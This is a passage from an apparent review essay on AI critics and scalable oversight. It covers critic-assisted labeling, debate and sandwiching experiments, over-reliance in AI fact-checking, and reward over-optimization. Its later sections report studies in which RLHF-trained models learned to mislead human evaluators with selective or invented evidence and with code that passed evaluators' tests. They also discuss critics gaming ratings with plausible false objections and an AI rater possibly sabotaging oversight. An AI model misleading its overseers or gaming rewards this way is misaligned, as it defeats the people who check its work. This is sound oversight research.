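A critic can also replace part of the labelers' work. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a reward model write a critique of each answer before scoring it. The model was 3.7–7.3% more accurate than standard reward models and language models acting as judges. A more accurate reward model can improve almost anything a developer trains with RLHF.

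This method discards disagreements between labelers and the model instead of using them to correct the labelers. To prepare the training data, the model critiqued both answers in each pair and scored them from 1 to 10. Yu and colleagues kept a pair only if the answer that people preferred also had the higher average score. Suppose a labeler preferred the neat function from the safe-directory task, but the model criticized its prefix check and scored it lower. The filter would discard this pair, so the reward model would learn neither the labeler's mistake nor the right preference. A project focused on oversight would send the pair back to a person, because the disagreement may point to a flaw the labeler missed.

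DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, went further and used a critic to train a model that writes mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *DeepSeekMath-V2*:

1. Mathematicians scored proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatal flaws.
2. The team trained a critic, which they call a verifier, to list the problems in a proof and give it a score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the experts' score.
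3. The verifier could still earn the full reward if it gave a flawed proof the right score but invented the reasons. Experts therefore rated the verifier's comments, and the team trained a second model on these ratings to check whether the reported problems were real.
4. The verifier's scores then served as the reward for training the model that writes proofs.

The proof writer also had to assess its own work. In simplified form, its reward was

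reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-assessment.

A model that presents a fatally flawed proof as perfect gets no reward. If it accurately describes the flaws instead, it gets up to 0.24, and a perfect proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. The model is therefore rewarded for admitting a mistake, but less than for fixing it before submitting the proof.

As the proofs improved, the experts had more trouble finding errors. The team showed them several of the verifier's analyses, which pointed out possible problems. This is a form of critic-assisted labeling. The team then automated this step too. The verifier analyzed each proof several times, and the second model voted on whether the reported problems were real. If enough analyses with the lowest score held up, the proof received that score, and if no reported problem held up, it received a 1. The team discarded unclear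 cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced all the human ones.

The finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students, where the best human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. To get these results, it wrote many proofs for each problem, checked them repeatedly and revised the best ones, so one can't tell from the scores how much of its performance came from training with the verifier.

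Still, this project is the clearest example of critic research mainly increasing capability. The critic helped human experts for a while, and the team used that experience to work out how to do without the experts. Defenders of scalable oversight can point out that the method also fits their theory, since checking a reported flaw proved easier than finding one, and the team found that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments. But experts can judge competition proofs, so this agreement does not show that the automatic labels would be right where experts cannot check them.

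### What CriticGPT's thirtyfold advantage measures

McAleese and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to match CriticGPT at catching inserted bugs, which suggests that critic training can add a lot of ability. For this estimate, they trained critics from models of several sizes, without the search procedure, and compared them with versions of ChatGPT of the same sizes. Larger models of both kinds missed fewer bugs, and they extended the trend for ChatGPT until it reached CriticGPT's level.

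The comparison with a model given 30 times the computing power covers only one skill, and it rests on an extrapolation that the team calls naive. The test bugs also resembled the ones CriticGPT had trained on. The result therefore doesn't show that critic training made the model as capable in general as one with 30 times the computing power.

But finding bugs is a valuable skill in its own right, and it can be dangerous. McAleese and colleagues warned that strong bug detection could help attackers who have a program's source code find ways to break into it. They did not think CriticGPT was good enough to change the balance between attackers and defenders. A better critic could change it, whether or not its developers built it to help labelers.

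### When safety benchmarks measure general ability

The experiments so far show that critics can add to a model's abilities. In *Safetywashing*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and several universities examine whether the tests that safety researchers use measure anything besides those abilities. The title refers to presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

The paper first gives each model a single capability score based on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The score is the weighted sum of test results that differs most between models, found using principal component analysis. Among the chat models in the study, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation in test results.

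The paper then compares the ranking of models by capability with their ranking on a safety benchmark. It uses Spearman's correlation, which, if there are no ties, is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. Suppose that four models rank in the same order on both lists, except that the top two have switched places. Then Σd² is 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 80%.

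The correlations were similarly high for two sets of questions that scalable oversight researchers often use, at 77.7% for GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and 88.8% for QuALITY (understanding of long texts). By comparison, the 12 capability tests had an average correlation of only 67.5% with one another. The paper concludes that GPQA and QuALITY are capability benchmarks, and that many oversight methods built on them are repackaged ways of improving general ability.

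The first conclusion is hard to dispute, since a model that knows more science will answer more science questions correctly. The second does not follow from the correlations. In an oversight experiment, researchers can use the same questions to test whether, and by how much, a critic improves a person's accuracy in judging answers, while keeping the answering model the same. The correlation between a model's own GPQA score and its general ability does not measure that improvement.

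*Safetywashing* makes a similar point about calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, almost entirely reflects accuracy when researchers compare different language models. The paper accepts that the score may still isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on a single model.

The paper also argues that researchers are unlikely to keep making such careful comparisons. Once a benchmark becomes popular, they have a strong incentive to raise the score by any means, including using a more capable model. The paper notes that people already apply the term "scalable oversight" to work that improves mathematics performance. Critique-RL, published a year later, fits that description well.

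Another objection to critic research follows from the paper's recommendation that safety researchers leave alone any problem that more capable models will solve by themselves. Critiquing may be such a problem, because larger models write better critiques, and even ordinary ChatGPT caught more inserted bugs than the contractors did. CriticGPT's thirtyfold advantage partly answers this objection. Larger models might eventually find the same bugs without special training, but labelers need a good critic now to rate the answers of existing models. The thirtyfold figure suggests a large gain in ability, but also that critic research achieved something sooner than scaling alone would have.

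### Whether a critic's purpose changes its effects

A developer can use the same critic for self-correction, to improve a model's answers, and for oversight, to improve human judgment. Defenders of critics can reply that these purposes differ, but the difference matters only if training for one produces a different critic than training for the other.

The results from Critique-RL suggest that training a critic for oversight overlaps considerably with training it to improve a model's answers. The first training stage rewarded the critic only for correct verdicts, which is close to what an overseer needs. On the MATH test with a smaller solver, the accuracy of the critic's verdicts rose from 66.5% to 78.7%, and the accuracy of the solver's revised answers rose slightly, from 44.2% to 45.9%. The second stage added a reward for correct revisions, after which verdict accuracy rose to 82.8% and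 revised-answer accuracy to 48.6%. A laboratory that trained a critic purely for oversight would therefore get some of the benefits of self-correction without training for them.

The overlap is incomplete. When Xi and colleagues rewarded only the revised answers, the critic remained a poor judge. Comments that help a model may also be of little use to a person. Jin and colleagues count a critique as useful even if it only suggests a direction, such as checking an edge case. A strong model might take that hint and discover that the safe-directory function accepts files from "/safedir_backup", but a labeler who had never thought of similarly named directories would still not know what was wrong.

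Research on flaws that a model detects but does not describe is the best example of work aimed at human judgment. A developer who only wants better answers can have the model write several and select the one it considers least likely to be flawed, without the explanation a labeler would need. Saunders and colleagues recommended more work on getting models to put into words the flaws they can already detect. Progress on this would help human overseers more than it would help a model choose among its own answers.

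The two aims also lead researchers to different tasks. McAleese and colleagues note that self-correction has worked most clearly when the model receives outside information, such as the results of running its code. Developers can often train on such information directly. Human judgment is most needed on tasks with no test or answer key, but most of the capability experiments do not use critics to help people judge those tasks.

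Better human judgment also makes models more capable. A labeler who notices that the prefix check is insecure teaches the model to write more secure code, which makes it both safer and easier to sell. Evidence that critics improve performance does not show whether that is their main effect. Separate counts of the errors that unaided people catch and the errors they miss would be more informative.

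Suppose that ordinary training produces a model that makes an obvious error in 20 of every 100 answers and a hidden error in another 10. An unaided reader rejects the 20 and accepts the other 80, of which 10, or 12.5%, are wrong. Two other ways of training might change these numbers as follows:

| Model | Obvious errors | Hidden errors | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
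| Ordinary training | 20 | 10 | 12.5% |
| Training that halves both kinds of error | 10 | 5 | 5.6% |
| Training that mainly removes hidden errors | 18 | 3 | 3.7% |

The second model makes the fewest mistakes, 15 in total, and would probably sell best. The third makes 21, but people can place more trust in the answers they accept from it. If critic-assisted labeling produced a model like the third, it would be hard to call critic research mainly capability research. OpenAI did not train a model on critic-assisted ratings in either paper, so we do not know which kind of model the method would produce.

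## Whether critics help people judge work that is beyond them

If critics are an early form of scalable oversight in the strict sense, they should let people correctly rate work that those people could not have rated alone, even with care and plenty of time. This is hard to test because researchers need to know which ratings are right, and nobody can tell them that for a task no human can judge.

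### Sandwiching

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) proposed sandwiching as a way around this problem. People without expertise use an AI's help to try to match experts' judgments, as in the later work by Bowman and colleagues. In one of Cotra's examples, expert software engineers train a model to write short functions, and people who cannot program then try to train it equally well. In another, the people training a translation model know only one of the two languages.

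An experiment in which people who can't program judge code with a critic's help tests scalable oversight in the strict sense, because they couldn't judge the code reliably on their own, however long they looked at it. Engineers can still check their answers.

Cotra added that the procedure should not rely on the researchers' knowledge of the subject. An engineer could write a good checklist of common bugs for non-programmers, but nobody could write one for a subject with no experts. Researchers should also be able to argue that people would not have to work much harder to supervise a model 10 or 100 times as large.

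OpenAI's critic experiments did not have this structure, since the people who planted flaws and the people who looked for them were similar workers.

### Missing information and missing ability

A judge can be weaker than an AI for two different reasons. She may lack information, for example because researchers have withheld the story a question is about, or she may have all the relevant information but be unable to work out the answer.

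Advice helps a judge who lacks information much more than one who lacks skill. A judge who hasn't seen the story can understand its decisive sentence, once an adviser quotes it, as well as anyone who has read the story. A judge who cannot follow a mathematical proof already has every line of it, so quoting a line to her doesn't help if she can't tell whether it follows from the one before.

A critic can explain symlinks in a sentence to a labeler who has never heard of them, and she can then confirm the explanation by running the safe-directory function. An AI that surpassed all experts would presumably know many facts that people don't, and a critic could pass some of them on. But the AI would also reason in ways that people could not follow, and experiments with withheld texts do not test whether a critic can help with that. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) warn in *FindTheFlaws* that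 success on problems made difficult by artificially limiting information or restricting searches may not carry over to harder problems.

Withholding a text does make judging harder in one way, because the judge cannot check what an adviser has left out, whereas a labeler who has the code can run any test she thinks of.

### Questions about stories the judge has not read

The best-known experiments with human judges date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are now far out of date. Most used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts.

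Bowman and colleagues had people answer such questions with limited access to the stories while chatting with an unreliable language model. They also used MMLU, a collection of exam questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects. On both, people with the model did better than either people or the model alone. Doing better than the model is the more impressive result, because it means people did not simply copy its answers. The exam questions require both knowledge and reasoning, so it is unclear which the model supplied. The model was also a general assistant that had not been trained to look for flaws.

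*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) tested debate with people in every role. Two debaters who had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who had not read it saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. For comparison, the judge instead heard from a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half of the time and the wrong one otherwise. Judges chose correctly 84% of the time after a debate and 74% with one adviser.

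The ten-point difference is good evidence that an opponent helps expose a bad adviser. It is weaker evidence of how much debate would add to advice from an AI that is usually right, because this adviser was wrong half the time.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the debaters with language models. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. Both gains are very large, at 28 percentage points, but the judges' only disadvantage was that they hadn't read the story. Anyone who could follow the debate could probably have answered the question after reading the story.

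Help did not always improve people's answers, even when the questions were about stories. Parrish and colleagues reported in two 2022 papers that neither one nor two rounds of debate helped people answer hard reading comprehension questions.

### Judges who have the whole problem

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of disadvantage in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using weaker language models as judges and stronger ones as debaters. Some tasks withheld a text from the judge. In others, on subjects such as mathematics, coding and logic, the judge saw the complete problem, and its disadvantage came from being less capable than the debaters.

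Debate led to better verdicts than a single adviser assigned a side at random on every kind of task. But compared with the judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the judge lacked a text. When the judge had the whole problem, the results were mixed. If the researchers had tested only reading questions, they would have greatly overestimated how well debate works on tasks that demand ability.

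The more recent study by Elasky and colleagues had somewhat more encouraging results. Its judges also had the complete problem, and a critic improved their verdicts in three of five pairings. This suggests that a critic can sometimes make up for an AI judge's lack of ability.

OpenAI's contractors could also see the complete problem in the programming competition trial, where critiques made no significant difference. The critics rarely found the bugs, so the trial could not show how people respond to a correct critique they struggle to follow, which is the case that matters most for the induction.

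If a critique is too hard for people to judge, they might still be able to judge a critique of that critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen et al., 2025) tested the hypothesis that the task gets easier at each level, much as checking an answer can be easier than producing it. The paper reported encouraging results from experiments in which people judged people, people judged AI systems, and AI systems judged one another.

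This is close to the experiment that Saunders and colleagues had suggested as a next step. In such tests, the last judge can read several earlier attempts at the same question, so she may do better only because more people have worked on it. The fair comparison is with a vote among the same number of independent judges.

### Fact-checking with a better AI

Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied a situation that developers increasingly face, in which the AI is already a better rater than the people it assists. People recruited online decided whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had rated each sentence, and the study treated their majority verdict as correct.

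The ordinary raters could search the web for information, but they lacked the fact-checkers' skill and probably some of their patience. This makes the experiment a form of sandwiching, although the task was not beyond human ability.

An AI fact-checker assessed each sentence 50 times. Each time, it split the sentence into separate claims, searched for evidence, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers discarded badly formatted attempts and took the majority verdict of the rest. They used the share of attempts that agreed with the majority as the AI's confidence.

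The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and individual people were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore let people decide those sentences and kept the AI's verdict on the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. People decided about 15% of the sentences and were about 11 points more accurate on them, which accounts for the overall gain of 1.6 points.

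They then asked whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. Ten separate groups, each with about 72 people, saw different parts of the AI's work or none of it. The table shows how often individuals in three of the groups were right on the 280 sentences.

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
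| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other numbers in its row and is not a published figure. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right, but much worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Researchers call this over-reliance, and it also occurred when people saw a verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning. Showing only a verdict, or reasoning without a verdict, caused no statistically significant harm.

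Only the search results and quotations together significantly improved overall accuracy. They raised accuracy when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong, even though the AI was less accurate than unaided people on these sentences. An AI can therefore find useful evidence for a question it tends to answer badly.

The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers compared nine displays with the unaided group. If none of the nine helped and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one would do as well as this one.

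One group saw something like a debate, with one model-written argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. This did not cause over-reliance, but the group was right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than people with no help. It was a poor test of debate, because this group had about twice as much to read as any other and the model had not been trained to argue both sides.

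### What over-reliance means for the design of a critic

A critic's comment usually gives a conclusion and the reasons for it, like the display that misled people most. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could cancel the benefit of involving a human.

But a comment, like the quotations, can also give the labeler something to check. A labeler can test CriticGPT's remark about the safe-directory function by running the code instead of trusting the critic's opinion. If the fact-checking results apply here too, a critic should supply a test or a source wherever it can and leave the verdict to the labeler.

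Paying people for accuracy did not prevent over-reliance. Jain and colleagues offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unaided people on sentences the AI got wrong. The bonus raised unaided people's accuracy on these sentences from 61.4% to 67.1%. With the bonus, the advantage of seeing quotations shrank to 3.5 points and was no longer statistically significant.

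Every display also made people slower. The extra reading time costs money, which a developer could instead spend on a second unaided rater.

### Raters who improve with practice

The benefit of the quotations also shrank as people gained experience. In a later round, unaided individuals from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. The table compares the two periods. In its last two rows, people decided by majority vote the sentences on which the AI had low confidence.

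| Who decided | Earlier rounds | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people, unaided | 75.1% | 82.7% |
| The AI alone | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| The AI and unaided people | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| The AI and people with quotations | 91.3% | 90.5% |

The quotations seem to have added two points in the earlier rounds, but some of that difference may be due to practice, because the people who saw them rated later than the unaided group and many had taken part before. In the later round, both groups worked at the same time and the difference was only 0.2 points. Seeing everything the AI had produced, including its confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

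This supports the skeptics' view that AI help partly makes up for inexperience, which a developer could also remedy by training its labelers. In both periods, though, combining human and AI verdicts worked better than using either alone, so the evidence does not support the stronger claim that people contribute nothing.

### Finding the flaw in expert work

Fact-checkers can look up most of what they need, but judging a plan for an operation takes years of surgical training. *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia and colleagues, collects long solutions to problems in medicine, science, mathematics, law and programming, along with some in Lojban, an artificial language. Experts identified the error in most of the flawed solutions, so researchers can check whether a judge rejected a solution for the right reason.

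A judge can reach the right verdict by luck or habit. For example, a labeler who distrusts long functions will reject some insecure ones, but if she doesn't know what was wrong with them, that habit won't help her catch a short insecure function.

Recchia and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 on two tasks. The first was to tell sound solutions from flawed ones, and the second was to name the specific error in a flawed solution. They scored the first with F1, which combines the share of sound solutions that the model accepted with the share of accepted solutions that were sound. A perfect F1 is 1.

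| Material | Telling sound from flawed: best model | Telling sound from flawed: experts | Naming the error: best model | Naming the error: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
| Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |

The medical exam comparison is unfair to doctors because it compared the models with a single clinician, while several clinicians had determined the correct answers. On surgery, a majority of three clinicians did as well as the best model. Still, by 2025 models could find errors in expert work about as well as individual experts, so a critic for such work is realistic, and newer models are probably better.

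The task in the last row most resembles critic-assisted labeling, because judges had to decide whether an argument about whether a program works was correct, and such an argument is much like a critique. Expert programmers often failed to say what was wrong with a bad argument. They scored even lower, at 26%, on arguments that reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons, and the best model scored only 40%. The experts also disagreed with one another, so some of these questions may have no clear answer.

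This is a problem for premise 1 of the induction, which assumes that people can tell good critiques from bad ones on some easy tasks. The tasks here involved only short programs. If a labeler rewards a critique for its correct conclusion and overlooks its faulty reasoning, training does not teach the critic to reason correctly.

*FindTheFlaws* provides material for a sandwiching experiment with critics but does not include one. Its models and experts worked separately, so the scores do not show how well a medical student would do with a critic's help.

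### Experts who can only rule answers out

If no single expert can judge an answer, several experts might each judge a part of it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the example of a patient whose illness could fall under any of several specialties. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong but can rule out heart disease. With enough judgments like this, developers can estimate an AI's accuracy without knowing any of the correct diagnoses.

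Suppose each question has K possible answers, and an expert rules out one wrong answer chosen at random. If q is how often the AI avoids the answer that the expert ruled out, its accuracy is

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four possible answers, an AI that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. The method needs more labels because ruling out one answer gives less information than identifying the right one. In this example, developers would need about 386 labels that rule out one answer to match the precision of 100 ordinary labels.

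This method addresses judges' lack of ability more directly than the reading experiments do, because no expert has to understand the whole problem. But it works only if the question has a fixed list of answers and each answer has an expert competent to reject it. It also measures only the AI's average accuracy and doesn't identify which answers are wrong. Yin and colleagues generated the experts' judgments from known answers, so real specialists have yet to show they can rule out options this reliably.

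### Judging AI safety research

Leike's plan for recursive reward modeling depends on people being able to judge alignment research done by AI. Such research often has no answer key, and it may take months to find out whether an idea works. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well people and models can judge proposals for AI safety research before anyone carries them out.

Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each, a researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale and reported strong confidence in both scores. Scores from other researchers implied the same preference about 77% of the time.

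The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Because there were so few pairs, each result is uncertain by about ten percentage points. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, but both performed near chance here.

The human results matter at least as much for critics. Sandwiching needs experts whose judgments are reliable, but the experienced researchers who served as experts here agreed with one another only 53% of the time before any discussion or filtering. Discussion alone did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only among the judgments that researchers were strongly confident in after discussion, and to 77% in the final selection, which also left out close scores.

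Both the researchers and the models might have done better with more effort. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought the models could also have done better with more resources. Fable 5 improved with more computation, from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest.

A model that judges proposals badly could still be a useful critic, just as the AI fact-checker found helpful quotations for sentences it tended to misjudge. Baig and colleagues found that some disagreements arose because one researcher had misread a proposal. A critic could settle these by quoting the relevant passage. Other disagreements were about whether a technique would work, which no one can confirm without running the experiment. A critic that raised such an objection would add another opinion to those of experts who already disagreed.

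### What the person adds to the AI's verdict

Assistance helped judges most when researchers had withheld a text from them. In the study by Khan and colleagues, assisted judges scored up to 28 points higher than unaided ones. In the fact-checking study, the best display added six points on doubtful sentences and almost nothing once people had practice.

The gains over the AI alone are smaller and less common. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' 2022 study did better than the model they were using. In the fact-checking study, people who rated every sentence with the AI's help did no better than the AI alone. The combination did better only when the AI rated the sentences it was confident about and people rated the rest. Human reviewers working with CriticGPT removed some false claims from its critiques, but other contractors liked the edited critiques about as much as the model's own.

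A simple formula explains why it becomes harder for people to add anything. Let A be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its errors that a person corrects, and s the share of its correct verdicts that she wrongly overturns. If her decision is final, accuracy changes by

c(1 − A) − sA.

A labeler improves on the AI only if c/s is greater than A/(1 − A), where c is her chance of correcting an error, s is her chance of overturning a correct verdict, and A is the AI's accuracy. For the fact-checker as a whole, with A at 87.7%, c would have to be about seven times s. On the doubtful sentences, where A was 60.5%, about 1.5 times was enough. If the AI were 99% accurate, the ratio would have to be 99. A labeler who wrongly overturned only one in 50 of its correct verdicts would then lower accuracy by about two points, and catching every error would raise it by only one.

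So people should not decide every case once an AI is generally the better judge. They can still decide the cases it is unsure about, if its confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. But then the AI decides most cases (85% in the fact-checking study) and selects which ones people see. They never see the errors it makes with high confidence. Calling this human oversight is fair only if people also check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

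Critic-assisted labeling could lose its human judgment in a way that is hard to notice. If labelers always agree with the critic, they still enter every rating, but the reward model learns the critic's judgments. The method then amounts to AI feedback recorded by a person. That may produce a good chatbot, but the labelers would not catch the critic's mistakes.

Jain and colleagues give reasons to keep people involved even when AI raters are more accurate. People may resist some tricks that fool an AI, they are the authority on their own preferences, and a future AI rater might sabotage the process. These reasons all depend on people being willing to disagree with the AI when they have grounds to.

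Developers can measure whether labelers do this by checking how often they reach the right answer when the AI is wrong. On the doubtful sentences, people who saw only search results and quotations did so 64% of the time. Those who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did so about 45% of the time, compared with 61.5% for people who had no help.

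## Whether the help survives when models are trained against it

Raters in the fact-checking study caught some of the AI's errors, but nobody had trained that AI to get errors past them. RLHF comes close to doing this, because it rewards a model for answers that raters approve of, including those they approve of by mistake. A rater who is accurate on a model's current answers may therefore become less accurate as the model trains on her judgments.

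Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the debate proposal and is now chief scientist of the alignment research organization Resolution, gave an example from the board game Go in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. A program trained only to beat one opponent of fixed strength quickly becomes a bad player. It learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses and loses badly to a stronger one. Irving, once a strong amateur, finds that his own game suffers when he plays too many weak opponents.

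### How optimization finds a judge's mistakes

A small calculation shows how an accurate judge can fail. Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are correct, 39% are visibly wrong, and 1% are wrong but look better than any correct answer. A judge who is fooled only by the last kind is right about 99% of the answers. Now let the model write n answers and let the judge pick the best, which is a simple stand-in for training. She picks a correct answer with probability

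0.99ⁿ − 0.39ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that none of the n answers is deceptive, and the second subtracts the chance that all of them are visibly wrong. If a critic exposes four fifths of the deceptive answers, only 0.2% of all answers still fool the labeler, and the formula becomes 0.998ⁿ − 0.398ⁿ.

| Answers to choose from | Correct pick, judge alone | Correct pick, judge with critic |
|---|---|---|
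| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 94% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 82% |
| 1,000 | about 0% | 14% |

Some selection helps a great deal, but more of it favors answers that the judge gets wrong. The critic delays this decline but doesn't prevent it, because the critic stays the same while the search for deceptive answers continues.

Researchers call the declining part of this curve over-optimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* defines it as the range in which a higher score on the training measure means lower true quality. The best-known experiment, from 2023, used a fixed reward model in place of human raters, so the researchers knew the "true" score of every answer. As training moved the model away from its starting point, the true score rose and then fell.

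*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a more recent measurement, in which the reward came from a rubric (a written list of criteria for a good answer) instead of a model trained on human preferences. In a run on medical questions, the training score and a separate, more trusted score rose together at first. The trusted score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then fell, while the training score kept climbing to 72%. By step 600 the model was worse than at step 240. On science questions, the trusted score fell 22 points from its peak.

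A judge's mistakes do not always lead to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a judge who gives every answer the same undeserved bonus still ranks them correctly, so selecting by her scores does no harm. The damage depends on whether her mistakes favor something the model can produce more of. In the calculation above, if the judge's 1% of mistakes were good answers she underrated, choosing from 1,000 answers would almost always give a correct one.

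A critic's benefit on a fixed set of answers can be a poor guide to its benefit in training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a study of reward models that reason in writing before they score an answer, much as a critic does. On test data, they consistently beat reward models that gave only a score. Once developers trained a model against them, the advantage shrank and often reversed.

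### What happened to human evaluators

The raters in these measurements were programs, so the measurements don't show whether a model can learn to fool people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), with 45 human evaluators and two small language models. One model answered questions about stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could compare what evaluators approved with what was right, before and after RLHF.

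The researchers did not tell the models to mislead anyone. For the story questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. They had noticed that people mostly checked programs with a couple of simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

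RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved of their work more often. All the rises in the table are in percentage points.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate before | Error rate after | Rise in wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 24.1 |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 23.5 |
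| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | 18.3 |

In the first row, evaluators who chose between two answers did worse than chance. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions do not explain the rise. Evaluators also became more confident in their wrong verdicts.

According to the evaluators, the trained model used selective or invented evidence to defend wrong answers about stories. Its programs were harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests despite being partly wrong. Training had reduced the common errors that people look for and find without help, but left the errors they miss.

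The evaluators had only three minutes for each question about a story, with a passage too long to read in that time, and ten minutes for each program. More time would presumably have helped, and the models were small even for 2024. The study makes a strong case for better assistance, but it didn't give any evaluators a critic, so it doesn't show whether one would have kept the error rate down.

Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been nearly perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did no better than chance on the misleading answers that RLHF produced by accident. CriticGPT trained largely on bugs that people had inserted on purpose. Developers who test a critic on such bugs may likewise learn little about how well it catches the bugs that remain after a model has trained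 against it.

### Persuasive objections to sound answers

Critics are subject to this pressure too. A critic like CriticGPT is rewarded based on labelers' ratings of its critiques, so it could learn to write objections that sound right whether or not they are. The evidence from Wen and colleagues is about answers rather than critiques, so it supports this possibility only by analogy.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a closer case, in which researchers revised the prompt of a system that identifies and explains defects. One revision raised a measure of how well the system's explanations matched the expected ones from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system did this by imitating the wording of the expected explanations, and the defects it reported were no more likely to be real.

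Whether inventing a flaw pays depends on how often labelers find out. Suppose a critic gains g when a labeler believes a false claim and loses l when she disproves it, which she does with probability c. On average, the critic profits from false claims if

(1 − c)g > cl, or c < g/(g + l).

If a critic gains as much reward for a false claim that goes undetected as it loses for one that labelers disprove, false claims increase its expected reward whenever labelers disprove fewer than half of them. If the loss is nine times the gain, false claims increase its expected reward only when labelers disprove fewer than one in ten. Developers can therefore make up for occasional lapses in checking with a heavier penalty, but this also makes the critic less likely to report real flaws it is unsure of.

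No penalty for false objections works if labelers can never disprove them, as with the objection to an economic forecast. Training a critic on labelers' ratings of such objections would not favor true ones over merely plausible ones.

False objections also change the model under review. If a critic often flags an unfamiliar but sound coding pattern as insecure, and labelers believe it, the model learns to avoid that pattern. Its answers then draw fewer objections but contain no fewer flaws.

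### Errors the critic shares with the model

A critic may also fail to report an error because it has the same blind spot as the model it reviews. OpenAI built CriticGPT from GPT-4 to find mistakes in GPT-4's work. The 2022 summarizer and its critic were the same model, so a misunderstanding could affect both the summary and the critique.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) states this worry about similar models in its title. A model may also favor its own work. The research group Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that recent models preferred their own output to better work by people.

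Shared errors limit how much a second critic can add. If two critics each miss a share m of the flaws, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

If two critics each miss 20% of flaws and their misses are uncorrelated, 4% of flaws get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 12% get past both, and with a correlation of 1, the second critic catches nothing the first missed.

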